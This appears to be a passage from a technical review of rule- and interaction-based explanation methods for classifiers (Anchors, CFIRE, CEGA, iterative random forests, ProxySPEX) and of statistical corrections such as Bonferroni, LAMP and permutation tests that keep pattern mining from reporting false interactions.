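Precision corresponds to confidence and coverage to support, but both are measured on generated cases rather than a fixed table. To generate a case for tabular data, the method keeps the values named in the anchor and takes the rest of the row from another record. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. Among the rules that reach it with high probability, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

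The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round it keeps the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision, running the model mostly on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Once it has found an anchor, it drops every candidate with lower coverage. This is safe because adding conditions never raises coverage, just as it never raises support.

Unlike CIE, this search doesn't require single conditions to pass a threshold, so it can find XOR. But every single condition of an XOR record has a precision of 0.5, the same as an irrelevant input, so the ten that survive the first round are random. At least one of the two relevant conditions survives 93% of the time with 14 inputs, but 19% of the time with 100. If one survives, the next round can add the other. If neither does, the search may still reach the pair in a later round, but with unnecessary conditions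 attached.

In a study with 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants to predict what a model would do with new records, or to answer "I don't know". This is a much better test than asking for ratings. After one explanation of a model trained on the census data, the results were:

| Explanation | Cases answered | Correct among those | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
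| Anchors | 43.1% | 100% | 13.0 |

Students shown an anchor recognized when they didn't know the answer. Those shown LIME got more of all cases right (about 61% against 43%), but they also got about 28% wrong. After a second explanation, accuracy on these data was similar, at 89.9% for LIME and 87.4% for Anchors.

Making anchors precise narrows their coverage. In simulations on three data sets, the average anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of new records. Near a decision boundary, anchors become almost useless. For one man whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high income, the anchor had nine conditions, which used three quarters of the information recorded about him.

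### Sufficient is not the same as interacting

An anchor with two conditions looks like an interaction, and an anchor with one looks like a separate effect. Neither impression is reliable:

| Function and record | Shortest anchor | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| AND at (1,1) | both conditions | 1 |
| AND at (0,0) | either condition alone | 1 |
| OR at (1,1) | either condition alone | −1 |
| XOR at (1,0) | both conditions | −2 |

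The inputs interact in all four rows, but two of the anchors have only one condition. In those rows, one value is enough to determine the class, and the anchor doesn't show that another value would also have been enough. For the monk-1 record above, Pastor reports that Anchors returned only {e = 1}, without a and b.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model uses only the degree for people under 30 and only the profession for everyone else. For a professional with a degree, {degree, profession} guarantees a high-income prediction at any age, and neither condition does so alone. But at any given age only one of them affects the prediction, so their second difference is 0 and they don't interact. Each of them interacts with age, which isn't in the anchor. If that person is under 30, {under 30, degree} is also a valid anchor. But suppose fewer than half of people are under 30, half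 have a degree, half are professionals, and the three inputs are independent. Then {under 30, degree} has lower coverage, and the method would choose the misleading pair.

An analyst can use an anchor as a short list of inputs to examine, then run the model with each of the anchor's conditions switched on and off. The inputs that the anchor leaves out need checking too, as the example with age shows.

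### Tests of Anchors from 2025 and 2026

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Anchors is still a common baseline, and Müller and colleagues compare CFIRE with it. Recent tests of Anchors have mostly found weaknesses.

Ribeiro and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that two anchors with different predictions would apply to the same case. Siala and colleagues repeated the original set-up with three data sets and four kinds of model, generated anchors for all the validation records, and used a logic solver to look for pairs that contradict each other. They found contradictory pairs in all 12 combinations of model and data. Depending on the combination, between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs with different predictions could apply to the same input. For gradient boosting on the census data, there were 3,195 conflicting pairs among 565 anchors.

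Two rules can conflict even when both meet their guarantees, because rules that are each right 95% of the time can disagree in the remaining 5%. The solver also counts any input that is logically possible, so some conflicts may concern people who don't exist. Ribeiro and colleagues expected few conflicts partly because they would show users only a few anchors, chosen to overlap little, whereas Siala and colleagues compared all of them. Still, an auditor who collects anchors from many decisions should expect contradictions.

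Logistic regression had the most conflicts on all three data sets. It is the only one of the four models that just adds up separate effects before choosing a class, and when many small effects add up, no short list of conditions guarantees the result. This may explain the conflicts better than Siala and colleagues' suggestion that the quality of anchors depends on how well the model predicts, which doesn't fit the loan data. There, logistic regression had the highest rate of conflicts (9.38%) with a test accuracy of 83.5%, while the neural network had the lowest rate (1.07%) and the lowest accuracy (82.5%).

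*ReasonX* (2026) copies the black box with a decision tree and reads rules from the tree. In a comparison on 100 test records, Anchors gave shorter rules than ReasonX, but they were less precise and covered fewer cases. Requiring higher confidence in the Anchors rules reduced their coverage further. ReasonX was also 10 to 100 times faster. These are the developers' own results, and the advantage would be lost if the tree copied the model badly. Anchors is known to be slow because it queries the model repeatedly for every record. *MAnchors* (2025) tries to reduce this work by storing the rules found for earlier records and adapting them to new ones.

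## Mining importance scores and the paths of decision trees

A condition can have high confidence for a class even if the model ignores it, because it may be correlated with another input that determines the prediction. Some methods therefore mine a record of what the model relied on instead of the raw input values. This record may list the variables that mattered to each prediction, or trace each case's path through the trees of a forest. Either way, the mining program searches for variables that often occur together.

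### CFIRE: variables that matter together

CFIRE, the method Müller and colleagues designed for tables of numbers, starts from the scores of an attribution method such as SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients. Its items are variables without values, so a record's itemset lists the variables that mattered to that prediction. For each class, CFIRE works as follows:

1. Score the variables for every record that the model puts in the class. A variable counts as important if it has more than 1% of the record's total score, ignoring signs.
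2. Find the closed sets of important variables that recur in at least 1% of the class's records.
3. For each set, take the records in which all its variables were important, and find the smallest box (one range of values per variable) that contains them. If the box also contains records from other classes, use a decision tree of up to seven levels to cut it into smaller boxes.
4. Choose boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most records not yet covered.

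The result is a short list of boxes for each class. One network in the study predicts whether a person gave blood in a certain period. CFIRE described that network's "yes" predictions with a single box, in which the last donation was one to four months ago and the total amount given was between 1,250 and 8,500.

Müller and colleagues used 14 data sets, seven with two classes and seven with more. They trained 50 neural networks on each, because equally accurate networks can make the same predictions for different reasons. They ran CFIRE with all three attribution methods and kept the most accurate set of boxes. For comparison, they tested Anchors first with the same number of rules as CFIRE and then with no limit. The averages below are calculated from the published results. F1 combines precision (how often a rule is right where it applies) with coverage of the class.

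| Average over 14 data sets | CFIRE | Anchors, same number of rules | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Boxes or rules | 13.6 | 12.5 | 29.0 |
| Networks without usable rules for every class (of 700) | 13 | 564 | 65 |

With the same number of rules, CFIRE had a higher F1 than Anchors on 13 of the 14 data sets, although the standard deviations across networks overlapped on five. Most of the advantage comes from coverage, because Anchors' rules are narrow and a dozen of them leave many records unexplained. Anchors was nearly as precise as CFIRE on average, and more precise on four data sets.

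Without the limit, Anchors had the higher F1 on eight data sets, but it used more rules. In Müller and colleagues' table, Anchors used 68 rules on a set of credit data and CFIRE used 14. That is almost five times as many, although they say the difference was up to three times. Anchors was also slower on nearly every data set. Extracting rules for the spam data took it about two hours on average, while CFIRE took just over three minutes.

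These results show that CFIRE's boxes reproduce the networks' predictions compactly, but not that the variables in a box interact. In both XOR and the additive function from earlier, with fair inputs, the two variables always have Shapley values of the same size, so each has half of the total score. Every record therefore produces the same itemset, {x1, x2}, and the mining step can't distinguish the two functions. A search for closed sets makes the additive function look even more like an interaction. Neither variable is ever important without the other, so the search returns only the pair.

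The two 1% thresholds also exclude almost nothing. The blood-donation data have four variables, so the average share of the score is 25%, but a variable can count as important with 1%. Even in the spam data, which have 57 variables, the average share is 1.75%. For three of the data sets, CFIRE had fewer than 100 records to explain, so the frequency threshold was less than one record, and a set of variables that occurred only once counted as frequent.

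The choice of attribution method can change the combination completely. For a network trained on the blood-donation data, CFIRE produced these boxes:

| Scores from | Conditions for "yes" | Conditions for "no" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | recent donation, amount in a given range | amount in a given range | 0.899 |
| Integrated gradients | amount in a given range | recency and time since first donation, each in a given range | 0.895 |

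With LIME, recency and amount appear to act together in favour of a donation, while with integrated gradients, recency and the time since the first donation appear to act together against it. Both explanations reproduce the same network's predictions about equally well, so a high F1 does not show which combination, if either, the network uses.

### CEGA: what members of a class have in common

CFIRE improves on an earlier method, CEGA (Characteristic Explanatory General Association rules), which Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis presented in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (2023). Like CFIRE, CEGA mines explanations of single predictions. It turns each explanation into an itemset of conditions, adds the predicted class as another item, and searches the itemsets with Apriori.

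Its rules can run in either direction. A discriminative rule goes from conditions to a class, and its confidence is the measure used in the previous section, P(class | conditions). A characteristic rule goes from a class to the conditions its members share:

confidence(class → conditions) = P(conditions | class)

In the invented table of 200 people used earlier, professionals with degrees make up 48 of the 75 high-income predictions, so the characteristic confidence of that pair is 0.64. "Profession" alone covers 66 of the 75, for a characteristic confidence of 0.88.

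CEGA then simplifies its list by removing any rule whose conditions include all those of a shorter rule with higher confidence. This makes sense for discriminative rules, where an added condition can raise the confidence. But in characteristic rules, an added condition can only lower the confidence or leave it unchanged, so a pair of conditions stays in the list only if both appear in exactly the same explanations of the class.

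The bank's AND rule passes this test, because every approved applicant has both a steady job and a clean record. But if the bank also approves anyone with a guarantor, some approved applicants will have a job and a bad record. "Job" alone then has higher confidence than "job and clean record", so CEGA would drop the pair if the explanations listed all the conditions that hold. Characteristic rules are therefore a poor way to find combinations when different sets of conditions can lead to the same class.

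Alkhatib and colleagues tested CEGA on 20 data sets, explaining boosted trees (trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). CEGA's fidelity was similar to that of Anchors, and it needed far fewer rules. CEGA did worse in tests by Müller and colleagues on their seven two-class data sets, where its average F1 was 0.37, compared with 0.86 for CFIRE. It gave usable rules for both classes for only about 9% of the networks.

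CEGA's published code allows at most three items in a set, and Müller and colleagues blame this limit for boxes that are too general. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because it made no difference in their blood-donation example, where CEGA's two rules have one condition each and CFIRE's have one and two. CEGA also cuts every numeric variable into five ranges of equal width in advance, whereas CFIRE fits its ranges to the records.

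How the rules make predictions may matter too. Alkhatib and colleagues combined them with a naive Bayes classifier, which can weigh many weak rules against each other. A characteristic rule can be a very poor predictor on its own, because a condition that most members of one class share may be just as common in the other class. Running CFIRE with the same limit of three would show how much of the difference comes from the limit.

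### Iterative random forests

The path a decision tree follows to a prediction shows which variables it used, so no attribution method is needed. In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) mine these paths to find groups of molecules that act together in cells. Their method, iRF, trains its own forest to predict a biological outcome. An analyst could also train the forest on a black box's predictions, but the paths would then describe the forest's approximation of that model.

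The first stage reduces the influence of irrelevant variables. An ordinary random forest considers a random selection of variables at each split, with every variable equally likely to be selected. iRF trains such a forest, measures how much each variable helps to separate the classes, and trains another forest in which the more helpful variables are more likely to be considered. It repeats this several times. No variable has to pass a cut-off, so one with little effect by itself can still appear further down a path, after a split that makes it useful.

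iRF next treats the variables on each record's path through each tree as an itemset. It searches these itemsets with random intersection trees, an existing algorithm that starts with a random path leading to the class of interest, then repeatedly picks another and keeps only the variables that all the paths so far share. A set of variables found on 80% of the paths has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of appearing in all of five random paths, while a set found on 10% of the paths has a chance of one in 100,000. Unlike Apriori, the search can find a large set without first counting all the smaller ones.

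Finally, iRF repeats both the last round of training and the search on resampled versions of the data (30 in the two biological studies). A set's stability score is the share of these runs that return it.

Basu and colleagues tested iRF on simulated data with 50 variables, four of which determined the class through an AND, OR or XOR rule. They also reversed 20% of the class labels. With enough records, iRF always ranked the right group of four above every other group of four after four or five rounds of reweighting. An unweighted forest never found it. The XOR result depends on their choice of cut-offs, which gave some of the four variables an effect by themselves. They built all seven of their simulated designs from AND, OR and XOR rules, which can test whether iRF finds interactions but not whether it reports one when there is none.

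### Fruit-fly enhancers and human splicing

The first biological study concerned enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on. Basu and colleagues had measurements of the proteins bound to each of 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos. About 10% of the sequences were active enhancers. Some of the proteins are transcription factors, which control the activity of genes. iRF found 20 pairs of transcription factors with a stability score above 0.5, and earlier research had already linked the two factors in 16 of these pairs.

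This 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other possible pairs also appear in earlier research. Another reason for caution is that the 20 listed pairs involve only eight factors, which can form 28 pairs in total. Two of the factors, Giant and Twist, are each paired with all seven others. A forest would produce this pattern if it simply used a few factors very often, because factors that appear on many paths will often appear on the same paths.

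Better evidence comes from plots of the share of sequences that were active at different levels of bound protein. Fewer than 10% were active when little of the factor Krüppel was bound, whatever the levels of Giant and another factor, Zelda. With more Krüppel, the share rose as high as 60% if both Giant and Zelda were plentiful. The effect of Giant and Zelda therefore depends on Krüppel, as an interaction requires. Basu and colleagues made these plots from sequences they had not used for training, so the pattern is less likely to come from overfitting.

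The other study predicted which gene segments human-derived cells keep when they edit RNA, a process called splicing. The data covered 23,823 segments and 270 variables. iRF returned a set of six variables in half of its runs. There are more than 10^11 possible sets of six, too many for a method that scores every candidate. But Basu and colleagues acknowledge that iRF does not distinguish additive from non-additive effects, and suggest testing for non-additivity to decide which sets to study further.

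One of the two additional scores measures how well the forest predicts using only the leaves whose paths contain the whole set of variables. The other measures how well it predicts when the values of all variables outside the set are shuffled. Neither score tests whether the variables interact, because two strong variables with purely separate effects would do well on both.

### When a shared path reveals an interaction

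Under certain conditions, the paths of a forest do contain enough information to tell an interaction from separate effects. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, analyse a simplified relative of iRF called LSSFind. They assume that the average outcome is a weighted sum of AND rules:

E(Y | X) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ · (1 if every condition in rule j holds, otherwise 0)

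Each condition requires a variable to be above or below a cut-off. A rule can have one or more conditions, so the model includes both interactions and the separate effects of variables.

The depth-weighted prevalence of a set of conditions is the probability that all of them are on a random path down a randomly chosen tree, where a coin toss picks the branch at each split. Only splits that improve the prediction by more than a small threshold count. For a set of k conditions, the prevalence can't exceed 1/2^k, because the coin has to land the right way k times.

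Behr and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a set reaches this maximum if and only if it is one of the rules or a union of several. They work through the AND of two variables. Half the trees split on x1 first and half on x2. After the first split, the branch where the condition fails needs no further splits, so the other variable never appears there. In the additive function, both branches still need the other variable. This gives the following prevalences:

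| Set of conditions | Maximum | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The pair reaches its maximum in both functions, so its own prevalence says nothing about whether the variables interact. The difference is in the single conditions, which reach their maximum only in the additive function. LSSFind can therefore recover the true rules if the analyst keeps only sets that contain no smaller set at its maximum. (The printed theorem has the inclusion the wrong way round, and taken literally would keep the largest sets.)

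The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the variables are independent of each other and that no variable belongs to more than one rule. The second assumption excludes XOR, which has no single correct list of rules to recover because it can be written as a sum of AND rules in two different ways. In the fruit-fly data, iRF reported Giant in many different sets. If those sets are real interactions, the theorem does not apply to them because they overlap.

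Behr and colleagues also assume that each split in the forest considers a fixed share of all the variables. If it considers too few, many splits fall on irrelevant variables, and if it considers too many, the trees no longer differ in the ways that separate interactions from other sets of variables. Basu and colleagues used the square root of the number of variables, a share that shrinks as the number of variables grows, though their reweighting partly makes up for this.

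The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the size of the rule. A set of k conditions holds in on the order of 1/2^k of the records, so the numbers of records and trees both have to be much larger than 2^k. For eight conditions, 2^k is 256 and the maximum prevalence is only 0.4%, which an analyst has to estimate accurately enough to distinguish from slightly smaller values.

### ProxySPEX: interactions in language models

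The methods above work on tables, where each column has a fixed meaning, but a language model's input is text, where every word can affect the meaning of the others. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's response to one text by hiding different selections of its words and recording how the output changes. Each word becomes a variable that is 1 if the word is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

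A film review of 256 words contains 32,640 pairs of words and nearly 2.8 million triples, so testing every combination is impractical. SPEX relies on only a few combinations mattering much, but it still needs tens of thousands of runs of the language model. ProxySPEX, a later method from the same group, needs fewer runs because it trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from which words are hidden. It then calculates the interactions from the trees, which take almost no compute to run.

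It doesn't count how often words share a path. Instead, it computes the Fourier coefficient of each set T of words:

F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S), summed over every set S of visible words

Here n is the number of words, f(S) is the output when only the words in S are visible, and |S∩T| is the number of words in T that are visible. With two words, the coefficient of the pair is exactly a quarter of the second difference. With more, it is a quarter of the average second difference over all ways of hiding the rest. For the four small functions, the coefficients are:

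| Function | x1 | x2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Additive | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The formula gives a single word a negative coefficient when showing that word raises the output. The additive function has a pair coefficient of zero, even though a tree representing it would have both variables on every path. ProxySPEX therefore tests for interaction, which CFIRE and iRF do not.

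Butler and colleagues tried it on four tasks:

| Task | Number of inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| Answering questions about Wikipedia articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | 256–512 words | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Matching pictures with captions | 60–85 words and image patches | CLIP |

Fidelity here is R² measured on new patterns of hidden inputs. On average, ProxySPEX scored about 15–25% higher than LASSO, a linear method that gives each input a single weight. LASSO stopped improving as the number of model runs grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as one would expect if LASSO was missing interactions. On the film reviews and the captions, ProxySPEX matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, and around 200 coefficients were enough to describe each prediction.

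The method still needs many runs of the model to produce a single explanation. In the largest setting, it needed 16,384 runs for a 256-word review and 36,864 for a 512-word one. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026.

ProxySPEX can also treat parts of a model as inputs. Butler and colleagues switched off different sets of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They used the results to decide which heads to remove, and the reduced model answered more test questions correctly than one pruned with LASSO. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers.

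The savings depend on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that if a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this with SPEX on 20 samples from the film-review and caption tasks. For each sample, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one word at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

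XOR is the clearest exception, because its pair of inputs has a large coefficient and the single inputs have none. Boosted trees choose each split for its immediate benefit, and neither XOR input offers any on its own. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do worse on functions with a few interactions that lack this hierarchy. If a language model combined some words this way, ProxySPEX could miss their interaction, just as HITON-PC and PC-Select miss the parents of XOR.

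The trees can also contain interactions that the language model does not. A single tree might split on "plot" and then on "acting" in only one branch, which gives the pair a nonzero coefficient. If the language model only adds the effects of the two words, later trees have to cancel that coefficient, and they may not do so completely with a limited number of runs. An analyst can check an important pair on the language model itself by averaging the pair's second difference over many random ways of hiding the other words. Each second difference takes four runs, so fifty take 200, which is few compared with the thousands needed to find the pair.

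## How pattern mining can mislead an explanation

A search through thousands of combinations nearly always returns some patterns, even if the classifier never combines its inputs. Some of these patterns arise by chance. A trained model always gives the same output for the same inputs, but an analyst's table contains only a sample of possible cases, so a condition that the model ignores may happen to occur mostly in records from one predicted class. Other misleading patterns are not due to chance and would remain in a table of any size.

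### Patterns that arise by chance

A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if there is none. Analysts often accept a finding if its p-value is at most 0.05, which means a 5% risk of a false discovery in a single test. The census inputs give 3,304 combinations of up to three items. If none were associated with the predicted class, about 165 could still pass this threshold.

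The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000015 here. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the risk of even one false discovery in the whole search, at 5% or less.

*Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) shows how many false rules a mining program can find without such a correction. Webb generated 100 tables of 10,000 records, each with 100 yes/no variables set by independent coin tosses, so every rule in them was false. The program searched each table for the 1,000 strongest rules and always found 1,000, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at the 0.05 level. At least one rule had a confidence of 61.8%, although the true figure for every rule was 50%. With the Bonferroni correction, the program found no rules in any table.

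The 61.8% also shows why the effects of top-ranked patterns tend to be overestimated. The search picks out patterns whose measured effects are too large by chance, so an analyst should estimate the effects again on records that were not used in the search.

A less strict aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, where m is the number of tests, and accepts the first k. With 3,304 tests, the threshold for the 100th p-value is 0.0015. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any relation between them, but its threshold for the 100th p-value is 0.00017, almost nine times stricter.

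In *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) suggest controlling the family-wise error rate where a false discovery is intolerable, such as in approving a medical treatment, and the false discovery rate in exploratory work. Controlling the false discovery rate would therefore suit a list of conditions to check by running the model, but a published claim that a bank's model penalises a particular group would call for controlling the family-wise error rate.

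Chance is less of a problem in large tables. If a combination splits the 48,842 census records into two equal groups, a difference of about two percentage points is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. With that many records, an analyst has to worry more about whether a real difference matters and what caused it.

### Leaving out patterns that could never pass

Suppose a model puts 50 of 100 records in a class, and an itemset holds in five records, all from that class. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that five records drawn at random would all come from the class:

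C(50,5) / C(100,5) = 0.028

This is below 0.05 but far above 0.000015. No itemset with a support of five records can have a lower p-value, because five out of five is the most extreme result possible. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the formula for the smallest possible p-value, C(n,s)/C(N,s), where N is the number of records, n the number in the class and s the support. At a support of 14 it is 0.000021, which is still too high. At 15 it is 0.0000089, so an itemset needs a support of at least 15 to pass.

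The statistician Tarone realised that the correction need not count itemsets that can never pass, because they can never be false discoveries. Counting fewer itemsets makes the threshold less strict, which makes it possible for some rarer itemsets to pass, and these must then be counted. The analyst therefore has to find a threshold that matches the number of itemsets that could pass it. For a long time this looked impractical in pattern mining, because it seemed to require computing the support of every possible itemset.

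Terada, Okada-Hatakeyama and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical significance of combinatorial regulations*, made it practical with LAMP, the limitless-arity multiple-testing procedure. They wanted to find groups of transcription factors that regulate genes together, without limiting the size of the groups. As *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) explains, the itemsets LAMP has to count are those above some minimum support, so an ordinary frequent-itemset program can list them. The table continues the example of 100 records, with invented numbers of itemsets:

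| Minimum support | Smallest possible p | Itemsets with at least this support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0000089 | 700 | 0.006 |
| 14 | 0.000021 | 800 | 0.017 |
| 13 | 0.000050 | 900 | 0.045 |
| 12 | 0.000116 | 1,000 | 0.116 |

LAMP finds the lowest support at which the product is no more than 0.05. Here that support is 13, so LAMP corrects for 900 tests instead of 3,304. This raises the threshold to 0.000056, nearly four times the original. *Redesigning pattern mining algorithms for supercomputers* (2015) describes a version that counts only closed itemsets, because duplicates always give the same test result.

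The saving can be much larger in practice. *Predicting heart failure onset in the general population* used LAMP to test combinations of up to four factors from a set of 288 variables, and corrected for 470,700 tests. If any of the 288 variables could appear in a combination, correcting for every combination of up to four would mean correcting for about 285 million tests.

Webb warns against correcting only for rules that reach a minimum support, which sounds like what LAMP does. In one of the random tables, 12 rules had a support above 2,600. Correcting for 12 tests would have set the threshold at 0.0042, and two of these false rules would have passed, each with a p-value of 0.0011.

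The difference arises because Webb's support counts the records where the conditions and the outcome occur together, so a chance association helps a rule to reach the minimum. LAMP counts all records where the conditions hold, whatever their class, so its support doesn't depend on the association. Li and colleagues' minimum support is also calculated without regard to class, so an analyst could safely correct for only the combinations that reach it. That would be wrong for CIE, the confident-itemset method, because it selects itemsets by their confidence for a class.

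### Shuffled classes and held-out records

Bonferroni and LAMP treat every itemset as a separate chance of a false positive. But {married, degree} and {married, degree, male} share many records, so if one appears linked to a predicted class by chance, the other probably will too. Permutation tests take this overlap into account. The analyst keeps the inputs as they are, shuffles the predicted classes among the records, and notes the smallest p-value of any itemset. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and sets the threshold at the value that the smallest p-value falls to or below in only 5% of the shuffles.

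*Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) used shuffling to measure how cautious LAMP is. With LAMP set to a 5% risk of any false discovery, the actual risk was between 2.5% and 0.05%, depending on the data. LAMP therefore misses real patterns that a less cautious threshold would accept. Part of the reason is that it also counts itemsets too common to pass the significance test. An itemset present in 95 of 100 records is as hard to test as one present in five.

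The Westfall-Young light method mines the data only once for all the shuffles. With 10,000 shuffles, it was at least ten times faster than an earlier permutation program in 14 of 20 itemset comparisons, and about a thousand times faster in six of those 14. The earlier program ran out of memory in the other six comparisons. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) describes a newer method that needs fewer resampled data sets and also works for sequences and subgroups.

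Webb instead divides the records in two, searches one part for rules, and tests only the rules found there on the other part. If the search returns 10,000 rules, the p-value threshold is 0.000005, however many rules the program considered. By contrast, in a set of shop records with 16,470 products, there are 1.66 × 10^23 possible rules with up to five conditions, and correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 3 × 10^-25.

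Splitting the data may not help in small searches. If an analyst divides the 100 records in half and finds 20 candidates, the threshold is 0.0025, and an itemset must hold in at least eight of the 50 test records to meet it. That is equivalent to about 16 records in the full table, slightly more than the 15 needed when correcting for all 3,304 combinations.

Webb compared the Bonferroni correction with the hold-out test on artificial data containing 40 true rules. Neither reported any false rules. The Bonferroni correction found all 40, while the hold-out test missed the eight weakest because its search stage kept only 1,000 candidates and stronger-looking rules took their places. Hämäläinen and Webb add that the hold-out result can depend on how the analyst splits the data.

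The main drawback of a hold-out test is that it leaves fewer records to search for patterns. In a medical study, for example, each record set aside means one fewer patient in the search. Explaining a classifier avoids this problem, because anyone who can run the classifier can search all the existing records, then collect new ones without known outcomes and use the classifier to label them for the test.

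Recent work applies the same ideas to other kinds of findings. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) presents LENS, which selects the interactions in a trained model that replicate independently. It uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure because the tests depend on one another. The earlier method DIAMOND controls the false discovery rate by adding "knockoffs", artificial inputs that have no effect of their own. Its guarantee depends on how accurately the knockoffs reproduce the joint distribution of the real inputs. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) extends the problem to models that take prompts and return text. It defines a search for behaviour patterns as an algorithm that sends a limited number of queries to a model and returns a set of hypotheses, and it judges the algorithm by the share of those hypotheses that are false.

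For findings about the inputs themselves, such as two words that often occur together, the analyst also has to decide what a random data set should look like. Two words can occur together often just because both appear in long documents, which contain many words. *ALICE and the Caterpillar* (Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato, 2025) generates random data that keep the length of each record, the support of each item and more of the structure linking the two. The patterns that count as significant then differ from those found under simpler random models. This refinement would change nothing for the recoded census data, because every record has exactly 14 items.

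### Rare combinations that the search discards

One reason to set a high minimum support is to exclude patterns that arise by chance, but this also removes real patterns. If being self-employed, working under 30 hours and being over 60 were independent in the census data, they would occur together in about 52 of the 48,842 records, or 0.1%. The true number may well be higher, since older people who work for themselves can choose to work less, but even four times that estimate would fall below a minimum support of 1%. The explanation would then omit this group even if the model treated it quite differently from everyone else.

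A minimum support of 1% requires 488 records, but a statistical test needs far fewer. Suppose the forest predicts high incomes for 24% of people, the same share as in the data. If eight people share a combination and all get that prediction, that is enough to pass the threshold of 0.000015. For the more common low-income prediction, 41 people are enough. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that infrequent sets can be the most significant of all, and that a search restricted to frequent itemsets never finds them.

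Tarone's calculation is therefore a better basis for choosing a minimum support than a round percentage. Lowering the minimum support makes the search take longer and return groups whose effects are hard to measure. With 52 records, the standard error of a percentage can be as high as seven points.

If certain groups matter for legal or ethical reasons, naming them before the search is safer. The analyst can then reserve part of the permitted error for them. For example, an analyst could reserve 0.01 of the 0.05 for ten named combinations and test each at 0.001. The other 3,294 would share the remaining 0.04, at 0.000012 each, which is only slightly stricter than before. If the table contains too few people from a named group, the analyst can look for more and run the model on their records.

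Hämäläinen and Webb describe a similar scheme that favours short patterns. It divides the permitted error equally among the sizes, then among the patterns of each size. For the census inputs, the thresholds are 0.0006 for single items, 0.000046 for pairs and 0.0000057 for triples. The scheme suits a model whose main effects come from single inputs, but it makes a rule that depends on three conditions together harder to find.

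### Conditions that add nothing

Some patterns are real associations with unnecessary conditions attached. In Webb's example, pregnancy is associated with oedema, a swelling caused by fluid. "Pregnant and female" has the same association because it describes the same people. "Pregnant and a data miner" should have about the same association because the occupation is unrelated to oedema. A search can produce thousands of such patterns from one real association by adding unrelated items.

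Acting on the longer pattern can do harm. Hämäläinen and Webb imagine a group of genes that causes a disease. A search is likely to report the group together with other genes that happen to be present, and doctors might then offer preventive care only to patients who have all the reported genes.

Corrections for multiple testing do not solve this problem. In the earlier invented table of 200 people, the model uses occupation but not education. It predicts high income for 48 of the 80 professionals with degrees (60%) and 27 of the other 120 people (22.5%). The p-value for this difference is below one in a million, so the pair passes a correction for 3,304 tests. Yet professionals without degrees also get a high-income prediction at the same 60% rate.

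The remedy is to compare each combination with its parts. Webb takes the records that meet all but one of the conditions and uses Fisher's exact test to check whether the outcome is more common where the remaining condition also holds. A combination must pass this test for each of its conditions. "Degree and profession" fails because the degree makes no difference among professionals.

Only requiring a longer rule to have higher confidence is a much weaker check. Webb notes that adding an irrelevant condition raises a rule's confidence by chance about as often as it lowers it, so nearly half of such rules can pass. Requiring a larger minimum improvement removes more of these rules, but also removes some that are real improvements. Li and colleagues use such a minimum, but a significance test would better account for how many records support each comparison.

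Webb ran these filters on real data, looking for rules with up to five conditions and a confidence of at least 75%. The rules could predict any item, not only a class. The last three columns use Webb's test against shorter rules.

| Data set | Rules found | Higher confidence than any shorter version | Significant at 0.05 | After Bonferroni | After hold-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 9,070 | 1,750 | 1,662 | 1,317 | 1,351 |
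| Letter images | 9,950 | 4,455 | 2,981 | 975 | 1,005 |
| DNA segments | 9,463 | 5,465 | 2,251 | 75 | 148 |
| Shop purchases | 9,887 | 8,199 | 3,315 | 51 | 101 |
| Forest cover | 9,988 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

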